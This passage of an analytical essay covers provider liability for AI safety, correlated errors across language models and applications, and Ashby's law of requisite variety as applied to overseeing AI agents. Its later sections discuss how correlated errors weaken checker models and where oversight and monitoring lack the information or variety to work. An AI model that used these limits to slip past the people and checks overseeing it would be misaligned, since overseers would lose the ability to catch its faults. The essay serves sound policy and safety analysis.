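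Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's quadratic costs and its lack of a direct model of competition between developers or their bargaining with the provider. Laufer and colleagues did simulate bargaining, but over the revenue split and before anyone invested. Tsoy's firms negotiate fees after the provider has invested, so the provider can charge for the safety it has built. Tsoy also replaces quadratic costs with a curve on which each additional piece of safety training data prevents fewer accidents than the last. With so many changes, it is hard to tell which one removes the backfiring.

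Like the other paper, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because it does not capture the full value of that work. Strict rules reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. In both models, safety work by the provider and by the downstream company adds together, so neither covers the case where only the provider can fix a fault. Tsoy also considers only lower-impact errors, which leaves out the catastrophic risks that are the main reason many people want duties on providers.

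My reading of the two together would be too strong if it treated backfiring as a forecast.

 Backfiring is better read as a risk to check for when drafting a rule.

### Liability, contracts and reputation

Measures other than a floor might stop a provider from cutting back. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several companies can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them with nothing to lose encourages that company to underinvest. It adds that product liability is hard to apply to model providers. The EU is trying to change this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), its revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to makers of defective components and software.

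Whether liability helps depends on what triggers it. If the provider in the worked example had to pay damages of 0.1 for each unit by which the finished product's safety fell short of 1, unregulated safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.55. But floors between 0.4 and 0.55 would now backfire, because the provider would still rely on the developer to bring the product up to standard. Tsoy similarly finds that making the provider liable for accidents changes little. Liability for defects in the provider's own model would be more useful, because the provider could not avoid it by relying on the developer.

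A contract could also keep the provider investing in safety. With a floor of 0.49, the provider gains 0.0575 by cutting its investment to zero, while the developer loses 0.1826. If the developer paid the provider 0.1 to keep investing, both would be better off than if the provider cut back. This only works if the developer can verify the provider's safety work and enforce the agreement, and a hospital software company that accepts a large provider's standard terms may be able to do neither. The contract also wouldn't directly help an injured patient, who is not a party to it.

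Reputation gives some providers another reason to keep investing in safety, especially those that sell products under their own name. Laufer and colleagues think competition between providers could plausibly reduce backfiring too, because developers could choose a model whose maker had invested enough in safety. That depends on whether developers can compare models' safety and switch without much expense.

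### Evidence from outside AI

Neither paper measures how a real provider responded to a rule on its customers. Laufer and colleagues say there were few observable examples of the effects of AI safety regulation when they submitted their paper, and they offer comparisons with other industries instead.

In the 1990s, American courts held the online service Prodigy liable for users' posts because it moderated them, while its rival CompuServe, which did not moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which protects online services from many such claims, partly out of concern that companies would stop moderating. A badly designed rule can thus discourage safety work by exposing the company that does it to liability, whereas the provider in the game cuts back because someone else has to do the work.

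The other comparison, Amazon's use of contractors for many deliveries, is closer. Journalists have documented fatal crashes involving those contractors, along with the strict financial and management policies Amazon imposed on them. Amazon denies liability and argues that the contractors are responsible. Some labour regulators favour "joint employment", which would make both companies responsible for protecting workers, much like floors on both players in the game. The case suggests that a powerful company may push safety costs onto its weaker partners. It does not show that a safety rule backfired, because there is no evidence in it that a rule for the contractors made deliveries more dangerous than they would have been without one.

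A direct test would compare providers' safety work before and after the introduction of a rule that applied only to their customers. The EU's high-risk rules could allow such a test from December 2027, but providers there will already have their own duties, and they sell much the same models in countries without such rules. Researchers would also need to know what providers spend on safety for particular uses, which companies rarely publish.

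## Homogenisation of faults across applications that share a model

When a provider cuts back on safety, every product that uses its model can become less safe, and a fault in the model can spread the same way. Epic's summariser, for example, used one prompt for every hospital. If the model behind it tended to understate how serious a condition was, doctors at many hospitals could have read summaries with the same mistake.

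Homogenisation happens when many applications come to have the same behaviour and faults because they share a model or its ingredients. The word can cover several things:

- **Sharing a component:** two applications use the same foundation model, training data or supplier.
- **Behaving alike:** they give similar outputs when they receive similar inputs.
- **Failing the same people:** someone who gets a wrong result from one also gets a wrong result from the other.

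Applications that share a model do not always share faults. Two hospital tools could use the same model but make different mistakes because only one leaves out old cardiology reports. AI can also make work look more alike than it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) finds that in data-science contests, coding assistants seem to make the style of programs more uniform while the overall approaches stay varied.

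Faults usually do the most harm when different applications fail the same people. If one bank wrongly refuses someone, they can apply to another, but that doesn't help if every bank makes the same mistake.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

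In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The theorem assumes that when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice in either ranking is still better on average than the second choice in that ranking. It also assumes that the second firm to hire does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt, although they would hire better people overall if neither did.

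A small case shows how. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to any employer. The firms' own rankings put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. (In the firms' rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking. In the algorithm's, it multiplies the probability by 0.46.) The average value of each firm's hire is then:

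| | The other firm uses its own ranking | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both choose it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they started with. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same list the first firm used. If it had made its own ranking, it would have assessed the candidates anew.

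The loss here is less than half a per cent, and an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would have left both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. The theorem supports the claim that accuracy alone is a poor way to judge a shared system more strongly than the claim that sharing usually does much damage.

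Also in 2021, Stanford researchers introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* and raised a similar worry. If a whole field built its products on one or two foundation models, those models' biases and quirks could appear in every product.

### Measuring how often everyone fails the same person

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

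homogenisation = observed rate of failure by every system ÷ (failure rate of system 1 × failure rate of system 2 × …)

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of those applicants, which is 10 in every 10,000. If the employers share a model and always make the same decision, all three will reject the same 10%, or 1,000 in every 10,000. That is 100 times as many, although no employer has become less accurate.

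The highest possible ratio depends on the error rate. If each employer wrongly rejected 40% of applicants, the ratio could not exceed 6.25, even though 4,000 in 10,000 people might have no offer. A regulator would therefore need to know the number of people affected as well as the ratio.

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. They trained models on data such as German loan records and the US census, using either the same people's records for every model or different records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed error rates. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it.

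Sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. In one experiment with classifiers that detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch had a higher ratio than those that used CLIP, a foundation model for images. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that CLIP's much broader training may have kept its classifiers from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs.

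The ratio also depended on how developers adapted the model. Fine-tuning all of CLIP gave a lower ratio than training only a final layer on top of the unchanged model. The same was true of RoBERTa, a language model, and changing just 0.08% of its parameters lowered the ratio about as much as fine-tuning them all. These models are small by current standards, but the results give reason not to assume that every application inherits a model's faults in the same form.

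Commercial products also fail the same people more often than chance would predict. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets. The companies included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of faces, the three systems misread the person's emotion in 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8% of pictures. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misread the same picture 3.8% of the time, but they did so 15.2% of the time, four times as often.

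Updates rarely corrected mistakes that both rival companies' systems also made. When one company's system improved, these shared mistakes made up 27% of the mistakes it could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. One Amazon update corrected 303 mistakes on a set of reviews, but none of these was a mistake that both rivals had also made.

### Do different providers' models make the same mistakes?

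Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of whether language models make the same mistakes, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

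When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Had they picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 13% and 33% of the time. Having the same developer or the same underlying design made agreement modestly more likely, by about 7 and 8 percentage points respectively on the first leaderboard. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, so a customer who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

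Kim and colleagues tested what this could mean for job applicants by having 20 models score 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same quarter. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

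Four papers from 2026 report how closely models' errors correlate, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. *Wavering Oracles* covers seven published models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* covers rough numerical estimates by small models, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* covers forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* compares models on 62 tasks.

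If *N* models have an average error correlation of *r*, averaging their answers reduces error about as much as averaging the answers of *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent models. Seven models with a correlation of 0.285 therefore reduce error about as much as 2.6 independent ones.

| Source | Answers combined | Error correlation | Worth how many independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wavering Oracles* | 7 | 0.285 | 2.6 |
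| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Claude and Gemini only) | 2 | 0.12 | 1.8 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Wavering Oracles*, a vote among the seven models got 88.6% of questions right, while the best model alone got 95.3%. The figures in the table vary too widely to assume one for a new task without measuring it.

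### Does similarity rise with capability?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, even after allowing for developer and design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. It sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its band. Its measure also subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the trend continues, a second provider's model will become less useful as a safeguard just as people come to rely on these models more.

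*Response drift across frontier large language models* reports the opposite pattern. The two best models it tested, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated errors, while the errors of a group of weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. This result covers only one pair of good models on 62 tasks, so it is more an exception to the trend than a refutation of it.

Mistakes in the tests' answer keys could also create some of the trend. Suppose 3% of a test's official answers are wrong and good models give the true answers to those questions. Those models will all be marked wrong and will appear to share errors. These questions would make up 3 of every 40 apparent errors for a model that scores 60%, and half of the apparent errors for a model that scores 94%.

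### Shared faults or hard questions

Models may also fail together because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and every model gets 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones wrong. Each model's overall error rate is 30%, so if their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 9% of the questions. They would actually both be wrong on about 15%, even if they had nothing in common except that the same questions were hard for them.

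In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, this time accounting for question difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Garg had also worked on the Kim paper, and Raghavan on the original theorem.

However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a "hard" question was one that many models got wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, this method counts it as difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models did not appear correlated. Their similarity became visible only when the analysis included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

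Other evidence suggests that difficulty does not fully explain the shared errors. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Toups and colleagues easily labelled a sample of the faces that every commercial system had misread.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would fail together. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much space a compression program could save by compressing two models' answers together, which increases with the number of patterns the answers share. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, using a score where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum.

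The score averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. Choosing dissimilar models might therefore roughly halve the excess but would not remove it. Tieman and Markou allow for wrong answers that attract many models, but difficulty could still explain some of the rest. They have not yet tested whether combining dissimilar models makes a system more reliable. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) offers some evidence that it does, finding that among models of similar capability, groups with more shared errors gained less from a majority vote.

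When every tool makes the same mistake in summarising a patient's notes, preventing the next one depends on knowing why. If the notes are ambiguous, switching providers will not help, and a doctor may have to examine the patient again. If the models learned the same error from similar training data, a checker with other sources of information might catch it.

### Two opposite conclusions

A fault in one model can reach thousands of applications. People draw two conclusions from this, and both need further premises. Some conclude that the law should bind the provider, because one repair can reach all of those applications. Others conclude that the provider should not be the only safeguard, because a fault it misses can spread just as widely.

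In *Regulation Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Foundation Models*, Gaske (2023) argues that regulation should focus on providers. He lists homogenisation among the new risks of foundation models and would make providers liable, on a sliding scale, for injuries they could have prevented with known and reasonably practical technology.

One central repair can fix a fault across applications only if the fault is in the model. Bommasani and colleagues' experiments suggest that this depends partly on how developers adapt the model, and Canvas Medical found that a prompt had led its system to confuse a patient with his father. The provider also has to learn about the fault, but often only the hospital using the application can see that a summary was wrong. Customers then have to receive the repair, and those using older versions or downloaded weights may not.

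A central repair is less effective when several providers share the same error. If five companies' models misread the same kind of note, all five have to fix it. The updates that Toups and colleagues studied suggest this may not happen by itself, since a company has little commercial reason to prioritise cases its rivals also fail. A legal duty could give companies a reason, but only if it covered those cases specifically and not just average accuracy.

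The blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, draws the opposite conclusion for public bodies. Because leading models have similar designs and training data, prue wants governments to buy from several providers, compare several models' outputs before critical decisions, and require independent verification where the stakes are highest. The precedent is a US military policy from the 1960s to the 1980s that required at least two factories to be able to make each critical electronic part. The post offers an argument but no new evidence, and its premise weakens the case for part of the proposal, because governments gain less from buying several models if the models are alike.

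A second safeguard is useful only if it catches some of what the provider misses. Suppose the provider's tests miss 10% of serious faults, and so does a separate check. If their misses are independent, 1% of serious faults get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, and if the two always miss the same faults, 10% do. A checker from another company may not be independent enough. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checking model from a different family shared as many errors with the model it was meant to back up as one from the same family did.

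Someone must also have the power to act on what the second check finds. The check must not lead the provider to do less, as a weak rule for developers can in Laufer and colleagues' game. If these conditions hold, a legislature can accept both conclusions. It could make the provider responsible for testing and repairing the model and still require a hospital to compare summaries with the original notes.

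### When uniformity helps

Raghavan helped to start the worry about monoculture but has also become one of the main critics of that worry. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that most objections to monoculture in hiring fail. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety. A single algorithm changes who those ten are, and it may make discrimination easier to find and fix, because the results follow directly from one ranking.

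They accept that different algorithms together can bring more information to a decision than any one of them. But a single system that combined them all could do at least as well, and often better. They are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice, since rival firms would have to pool their tools.

Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who got jobs tended to get ones they preferred, because several firms wanted the same people. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to be hired, compared with about seven times when firms chose at random, so people with time to send many applications had less of an advantage. The firms did worst with a single randomly chosen model and best with the latest models from different companies. Those models were more accurate than randomly selected models,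 but also more alike.

Uniformity can also be fairer in a simple sense. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. If each bank uses a different model, two people with identical finances may get different answers depending on where they apply. But that disagreement also gives someone wrongly refused by one bank a chance of being accepted by another.

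The argument from a fixed number of jobs does not apply to most safety problems. When a tool leaves a heart condition out of one patient's summary, no other patient benefits. Every patient could have an accurate summary, so each shared mistake adds to the total harm. Hiring is therefore one of the settings where homogenisation does the least harm overall, although much of the research is about it.

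People also share mistakes. Toups and colleagues found that dermatologists' diagnoses from photographs were more homogeneous than those of AI models. But the models' diagnoses were more homogeneous for darker skin than for lighter skin, while the doctors' were about equally homogeneous for both. Replacing doctors with models might therefore reduce shared errors on average but concentrate them on some patients.

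### Whether different applications undo a shared fault

Developers' own prompts, data and filters may only partly keep their applications from sharing faults with others built on the same model. A filter that checks every dose against a database will catch some errors whatever model produced them, but other changes may do little. Kim and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's prompts and settings did not fix the lack of variety in the code it wrote. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices in a game that rewarded different ones, while human players learned to differ.

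Long before language models, software engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail at different times. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson's test of this idea, in which separately written programs still failed together. Separate teams can find the same parts of a task difficult, and two companies that build on the same foundation model start with even more in common.

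None of these experiments compares finished products that different companies have built on the same language model, so nobody can yet say how many of a model's faults survive in those products. Goemans and colleagues list monoculture among the effects of wide use that nobody can predict by testing a model alone. Testing each application separately would not reveal it either. Kim and colleagues note that New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but that few researchers have studied what happens when several firms share one. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants, separate audits will each show 10% whether the employers reject the same people or different ones. To tell the difference, an auditor would need all three employers' decisions about the same applicants.

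## Ashby's law of requisite variety applied to oversight

An auditor who compares decisions across many companies has to cope with all the different ways those companies use AI. Several recent papers on how much variety an overseer of AI can handle draw on the law of requisite variety from W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby was a founder of cybernetics, the study of how machines and living things regulate themselves.

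Variety here means the number of distinct states or responses a system can show. Ashby gives the example of a press photographer with twenty subjects, each at a different distance and in different light. The photographer needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make all the pictures equally sharp and bright. The law applies the same requirement to any system meant to keep a result steady while conditions change.

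### A game between a disturbance and a regulator

Ashby describes regulation as a game. A disturbance comes first, such as someone putting a cold flask into a tank of warm water. The regulator sees it and chooses a response, such as turning up the heater. A table gives the outcome for each combination of disturbance and response, and the regulator succeeds if the outcome is acceptable.

The following table has four disturbances and two responses, and the letters stand for outcomes:

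| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

If the regulator always chooses X, all four outcomes occur. If it answers the four disturbances with X, Y, X and Y, only *a* and *c* occur. Two is the fewest outcomes it can achieve. Each outcome appears only once in each column, so two responses can produce the same outcome for at most two disturbances.

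The same reasoning works for a table of any size. If no outcome appears twice in a column, then:

number of distinct outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

If both *a* and *c* are acceptable, two responses are enough. If only *a* is acceptable, the regulator fails whenever disturbance 3 or 4 occurs. The bound is a minimum, so a regulator with more than enough responses can still fail if its responses are the wrong ones.

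Ashby stresses that the law is a fact about tables, so no experiment could overturn it. Experiments can only show which table describes a real situation. Anyone who applies the law to AI therefore has to specify the disturbances, responses and acceptable outcomes.

### When one response is enough

The bound assumes that no single response gives the same outcome for two disturbances. Another of Ashby's tables breaks this condition:

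| | Response α | Response β | Response γ | Response δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | d | a | a |
| Disturbance 2 | a | d | a | d |
| Disturbance 3 | d | a | a | a |
| Disturbance 4 | d | b | a | b |
| Disturbance 5 | d | a | b | d |

Suppose the goal is outcome *a*. Response γ achieves it for the first four disturbances, and β achieves it for the fifth. Two responses are therefore enough to produce the same outcome for all five disturbances, although the simple bound would require at least three outcomes. If disturbance 5 never happened, the regulator could choose γ every time without checking which disturbance had occurred.

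Ashby adjusts the bound for such cases. If a response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, he divides the minimum number of outcomes by *k*. Here *k* is 4, so the minimum for two responses is 5 ÷ (2 × 4), which rounds up to one.

Ashby also compares two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without the tortoise needing to know which is coming. A fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and meet each attack with a suitable parry. The simple bound applies to the fencer but not to the tortoise, so whether it applies to AI oversight depends on which of them oversight resembles.

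### Information about the disturbance

Ashby's second version of the law accounts for how responses are chosen as well as how many there are. A fencer who knows a hundred parries but chooses them at random will soon lose. This version uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits.

Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The law then becomes:

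H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The proof has three steps:

- The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response is the same whichever comes first, so H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R).
- By the no-repeat condition, once the response is fixed, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(D|R) ≤ H(E|R).
- The joint uncertainty of response and outcome, H(R) + H(E|R), cannot exceed H(R) + H(E).

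Together these give H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges into the law.

In the first table, suppose the four disturbances are equally likely, so H(D) is 2 bits. A regulator that matches its response to the disturbance has an H(R) of 1 bit and an H(R|D) of 0, so the outcome has at least 1 bit of entropy. If the regulator instead chooses its response by tossing a coin, H(R) and H(R|D) are both 1 bit, and the minimum rises to 2 bits, the same as if it had done nothing.

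The quantity H(R) − H(R|D) is the mutual information between response and disturbance, meaning how much one reveals about the other. So a regulator can remove no more uncertainty than it has information about the disturbance. Ashby writes that its capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. He links this to Claude Shannon's result that a correction channel can remove no more noise from a message than the amount of information the channel carries.

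The channel can fail at its input or its output. Ashby's examples include a driver who cannot see through a rainy windscreen and a ship with a stuck rudder.

Some regulators detect a disturbance only by its effects. A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has started to change, and Ashby shows that such a regulator can never be perfect, because the steadier it keeps the temperature, the less information it receives. It can still be very useful when small errors warn of large ones. A provider that relies on incident reports is in a similar position. Reports of minor mistakes in summaries could help it prevent serious ones, but incident reports would be little help if the first incident was a catastrophe.

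Outcomes can have low entropy and still be bad. A tool that described every heart condition as moderate would have an outcome entropy of zero, but it would be wrong about every mild or severe condition. Ashby's law doesn't specify which outcomes are acceptable, so someone has to decide that separately.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later proved a related theorem with Roger Conant. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) concludes that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must model the system it regulates. People often cite the theorem to argue that overseers must understand what they oversee.

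The proof supports the narrower claim that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two different ways. If the two responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by sticking to one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, the second response is an unnecessary complication. Conant and Ashby call the regulator's mapping from states to responses a model.

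That is much less than most people mean by a model. The blogger johnswentworth (2023) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that such a regulator need not reconstruct the values of the system's variables internally, and says the original paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". In Ashby's second table, if disturbance 5 never happened, a regulator that always chose γ would satisfy the theorem without any information about the disturbance.

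johnswentworth also offers a revised theorem, in which a bottleneck in the flow of information can force a regulator to build a model in the usual sense. The original theorem does not show that a hospital must understand how a language model works before it can oversee a summarising tool. The hospital may only need to tell apart the cases that call for different actions.

### The argument for spreading oversight across applications

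Applied to the dispute over providers and applications, the law suggests an argument with three premises:

- People use foundation models in an enormous number of different settings.
- A provider applies a uniform policy to all of them, so it has few responses.
- A regulator with few responses cannot keep so many different uses within acceptable bounds.

The conclusion is that regulation must happen separately at each application. The argument gives a mathematical form to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that harm depends on context. It also fits the case of the UC San Diego summariser, which uses a single prompt for every hospital. But each premise and the inference to the conclusion need qualifying.

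#### How much the settings differ

A provider with thousands of customers may face fewer kinds of problem than it has customers. According to Ashby, a regulator that seems too small for its task can accept lower standards or become more powerful. Otherwise, it can succeed only if it discovers that the disturbances vary less than they first appeared to.

The same safeguard could work for many AI applications. For example, one safeguard might stop both a tool for cardiologists and a tool for kidney specialists from changing the severity recorded in a specialist's report, even though the tools may look very different. If applications share faults because they share a model, the provider also has fewer distinct faults to deal with.

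Repetition can make variety look larger than it is. Suppose a water tank is disturbed 400 times in a year, each time by a draught, sunshine or a cold flask. There are 3⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences, but a machine with one correct response to each of the three disturbances can handle every sequence. Ashby adds that a person can build such a machine and leave it to do the regulating. Similarly, a provider that receives a billion requests does not need a different kind of safeguard for each one.

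The premise is much stronger for decisions that depend on one patient's condition or the details of one payment, because those facts combine in many ways and can change overnight.

#### How many responses a provider has

A provider that publishes only one usage policy can still treat customers differently. Anthropic has had a separate policy for government customers and several tiers of access for security professionals. A trained model also responds to different requests in different ways, so its behaviour is far more varied than its provider's written rules.

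In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it can do) from its effective variety (what it will do), and argue that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard but have settings that never let it run at full power. Similarly, a provider may be able to write a different prompt for each hospital but use one for all of them because that is cheaper.

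A lack of information limits providers more than a lack of responses does. Suppose a defender and an attacker send the same request to find a security flaw, and the provider sees only the text. However many responses the provider had available, it could not match them to the two people. Someone who knew which person was the attacker would need only two responses, to help or to refuse.

Providers can get more information by checking customers' identities, monitoring patterns of use or asking for incident reports, though customers may not want to share the data. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's machines, the provider normally receives no information about its use, so no amount of variety within the provider would help.

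#### What a uniform policy can achieve

How many responses a provider needs depends on its goal. Suppose it receives 1,000 kinds of request, of which ten are dangerous whoever makes them. To block those ten and allow the rest, it needs two responses. Telling the two groups apart takes at most 1 bit of information per request, however many kinds of request there are. A ban on sexual images of children can work like this. Ensuring that every summary suits the patient and the doctor takes much more information.

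Model providers and software companies can also prevent disturbances. Anthropic did this when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release, since people without the model could not misuse it. A software company can do the same by giving an agent no access to the payment system, so nobody has to judge whether each payment would be safe.

Both methods can cost legitimate users something, and the law of requisite variety puts no value on what a restriction prevents people from doing.

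#### Who does the regulating

Ashby's law applies to hospitals, sector regulators and human reviewers as much as to providers. In Colorado, the attorney general alone will enforce the new AI law against every developer and deployer it covers. A doctor who can only accept or reject a summary of a patient's notes has two possible responses, and one who doesn't read the original notes has very little information for choosing between them.

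The hospital at UC San Diego could see mistakes but had no way to correct them, while the vendor and the provider could change the system but did not normally see the patient. Moving a duty from the companies to the hospital would not enable the hospital to correct mistakes. Letting the hospital edit the prompt, or sending its reports of mistakes to someone who could act on them, would help more.

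Ashby also explains how several people can share one selection. Choosing one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7 bits. If one person supplies 2 bits and another supplies 3, someone must still supply about 0.7. Similarly, a provider could rule out some uses of a model and a hospital could choose among the rest. Together they supply at most the sum of their separate contributions, and less if they duplicate each other's work.

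Ashby's law does not require the overseer and the provider to have different owners, so the case for independent oversight has to rest on other reasons. A provider could run a separate filter for each customer, or place its own staff in hospitals, and have as much variety as many independent firms.

The result also depends on what one counts as the regulator. Ashby wrote that, according to the law, Hitler's control over Germany amounted to the power of one man. This leaves out the officials and police who carried out his orders. Likewise, a provider's safety team looks tiny compared with the thousands of applications it oversees, but not when its automatic filters are counted with it. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby’s law of requisite variety*, says that applying the law to the management of institutions is arguably "more art than science".

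### An inequality that cannot fail

Some recent work tries to turn the law into an engineering test. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, propose a system of controls for companies that run many AI agents. They argue that agents' behaviour becomes rapidly more varied as a company adds agents and tools, while people's capacity to oversee them stays the same. Unaided human oversight therefore fails "mathematically, not managerially". They give this condition for adequate oversight:

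H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O)

Here H(A) is the entropy of the agents' behaviour and H(O) is the variety of the oversight system. But every oversight system meets this condition, because the right-hand side is the mutual information between the agents' behaviour and the oversight, which can never exceed the entropy of either.

For example, suppose agents have eight equally likely behaviours, so H(A) is 3 bits, and the overseer approves all of them, so H(O) is zero. The approvals give no information about what the agents did, so H(A|O) is still 3 bits and the right-hand side is also zero. The condition therefore holds even though no oversight is taking place.

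Ashby's version implies a condition that oversight can fail to meet. If a company can tolerate *T* bits of uncertainty in the outcome, the mutual information between behaviour and oversight must be at least H(A) − *T*. With eight behaviours and only one acceptable outcome, the minimum is 3 bits, which an overseer who approves everything does not reach.

Even this corrected test assumes that no response gives the same outcome for two behaviours. But if the overseer can stop any agent safely and wants to let harmless behaviour continue, it only needs to distinguish the behaviours to stop from the ones to allow, which takes at most 1 bit.

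Telukunta and colleagues also give a second condition, which they want companies to meet at the busiest times and not just on average:

human variety × *G* ≥ agent variety

*G* is the gain from tools that help people oversee more, such as automated triage and summaries. This condition is a real constraint because it can fail, but to apply it, a company would have to measure human variety, agent variety and *G* in compatible ways. Telukunta and colleagues give examples of *G* but no unit for measuring it. They want any shortfall to block deployment, yet two companies with the same agents and reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about whether to deploy because they measured these quantities differently.

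Their recommended controls also suggest that overseers don't need a separate response for every behaviour, since spending limits, restricted access to tools and kill switches each deal with many kinds of failure. These controls are sensible, and a company can adopt them without calculating variety.

Telukunta and colleagues also studied public evidence about agents. They report that 82% of documented failures in production involved more than one layer of their framework, for instance when one agent's mistake spread to others. All 35 deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their maturity scale. These findings may be a reason to improve oversight, but they do not test whether oversight starts to fail where either inequality predicts.

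### Records that hide the difference

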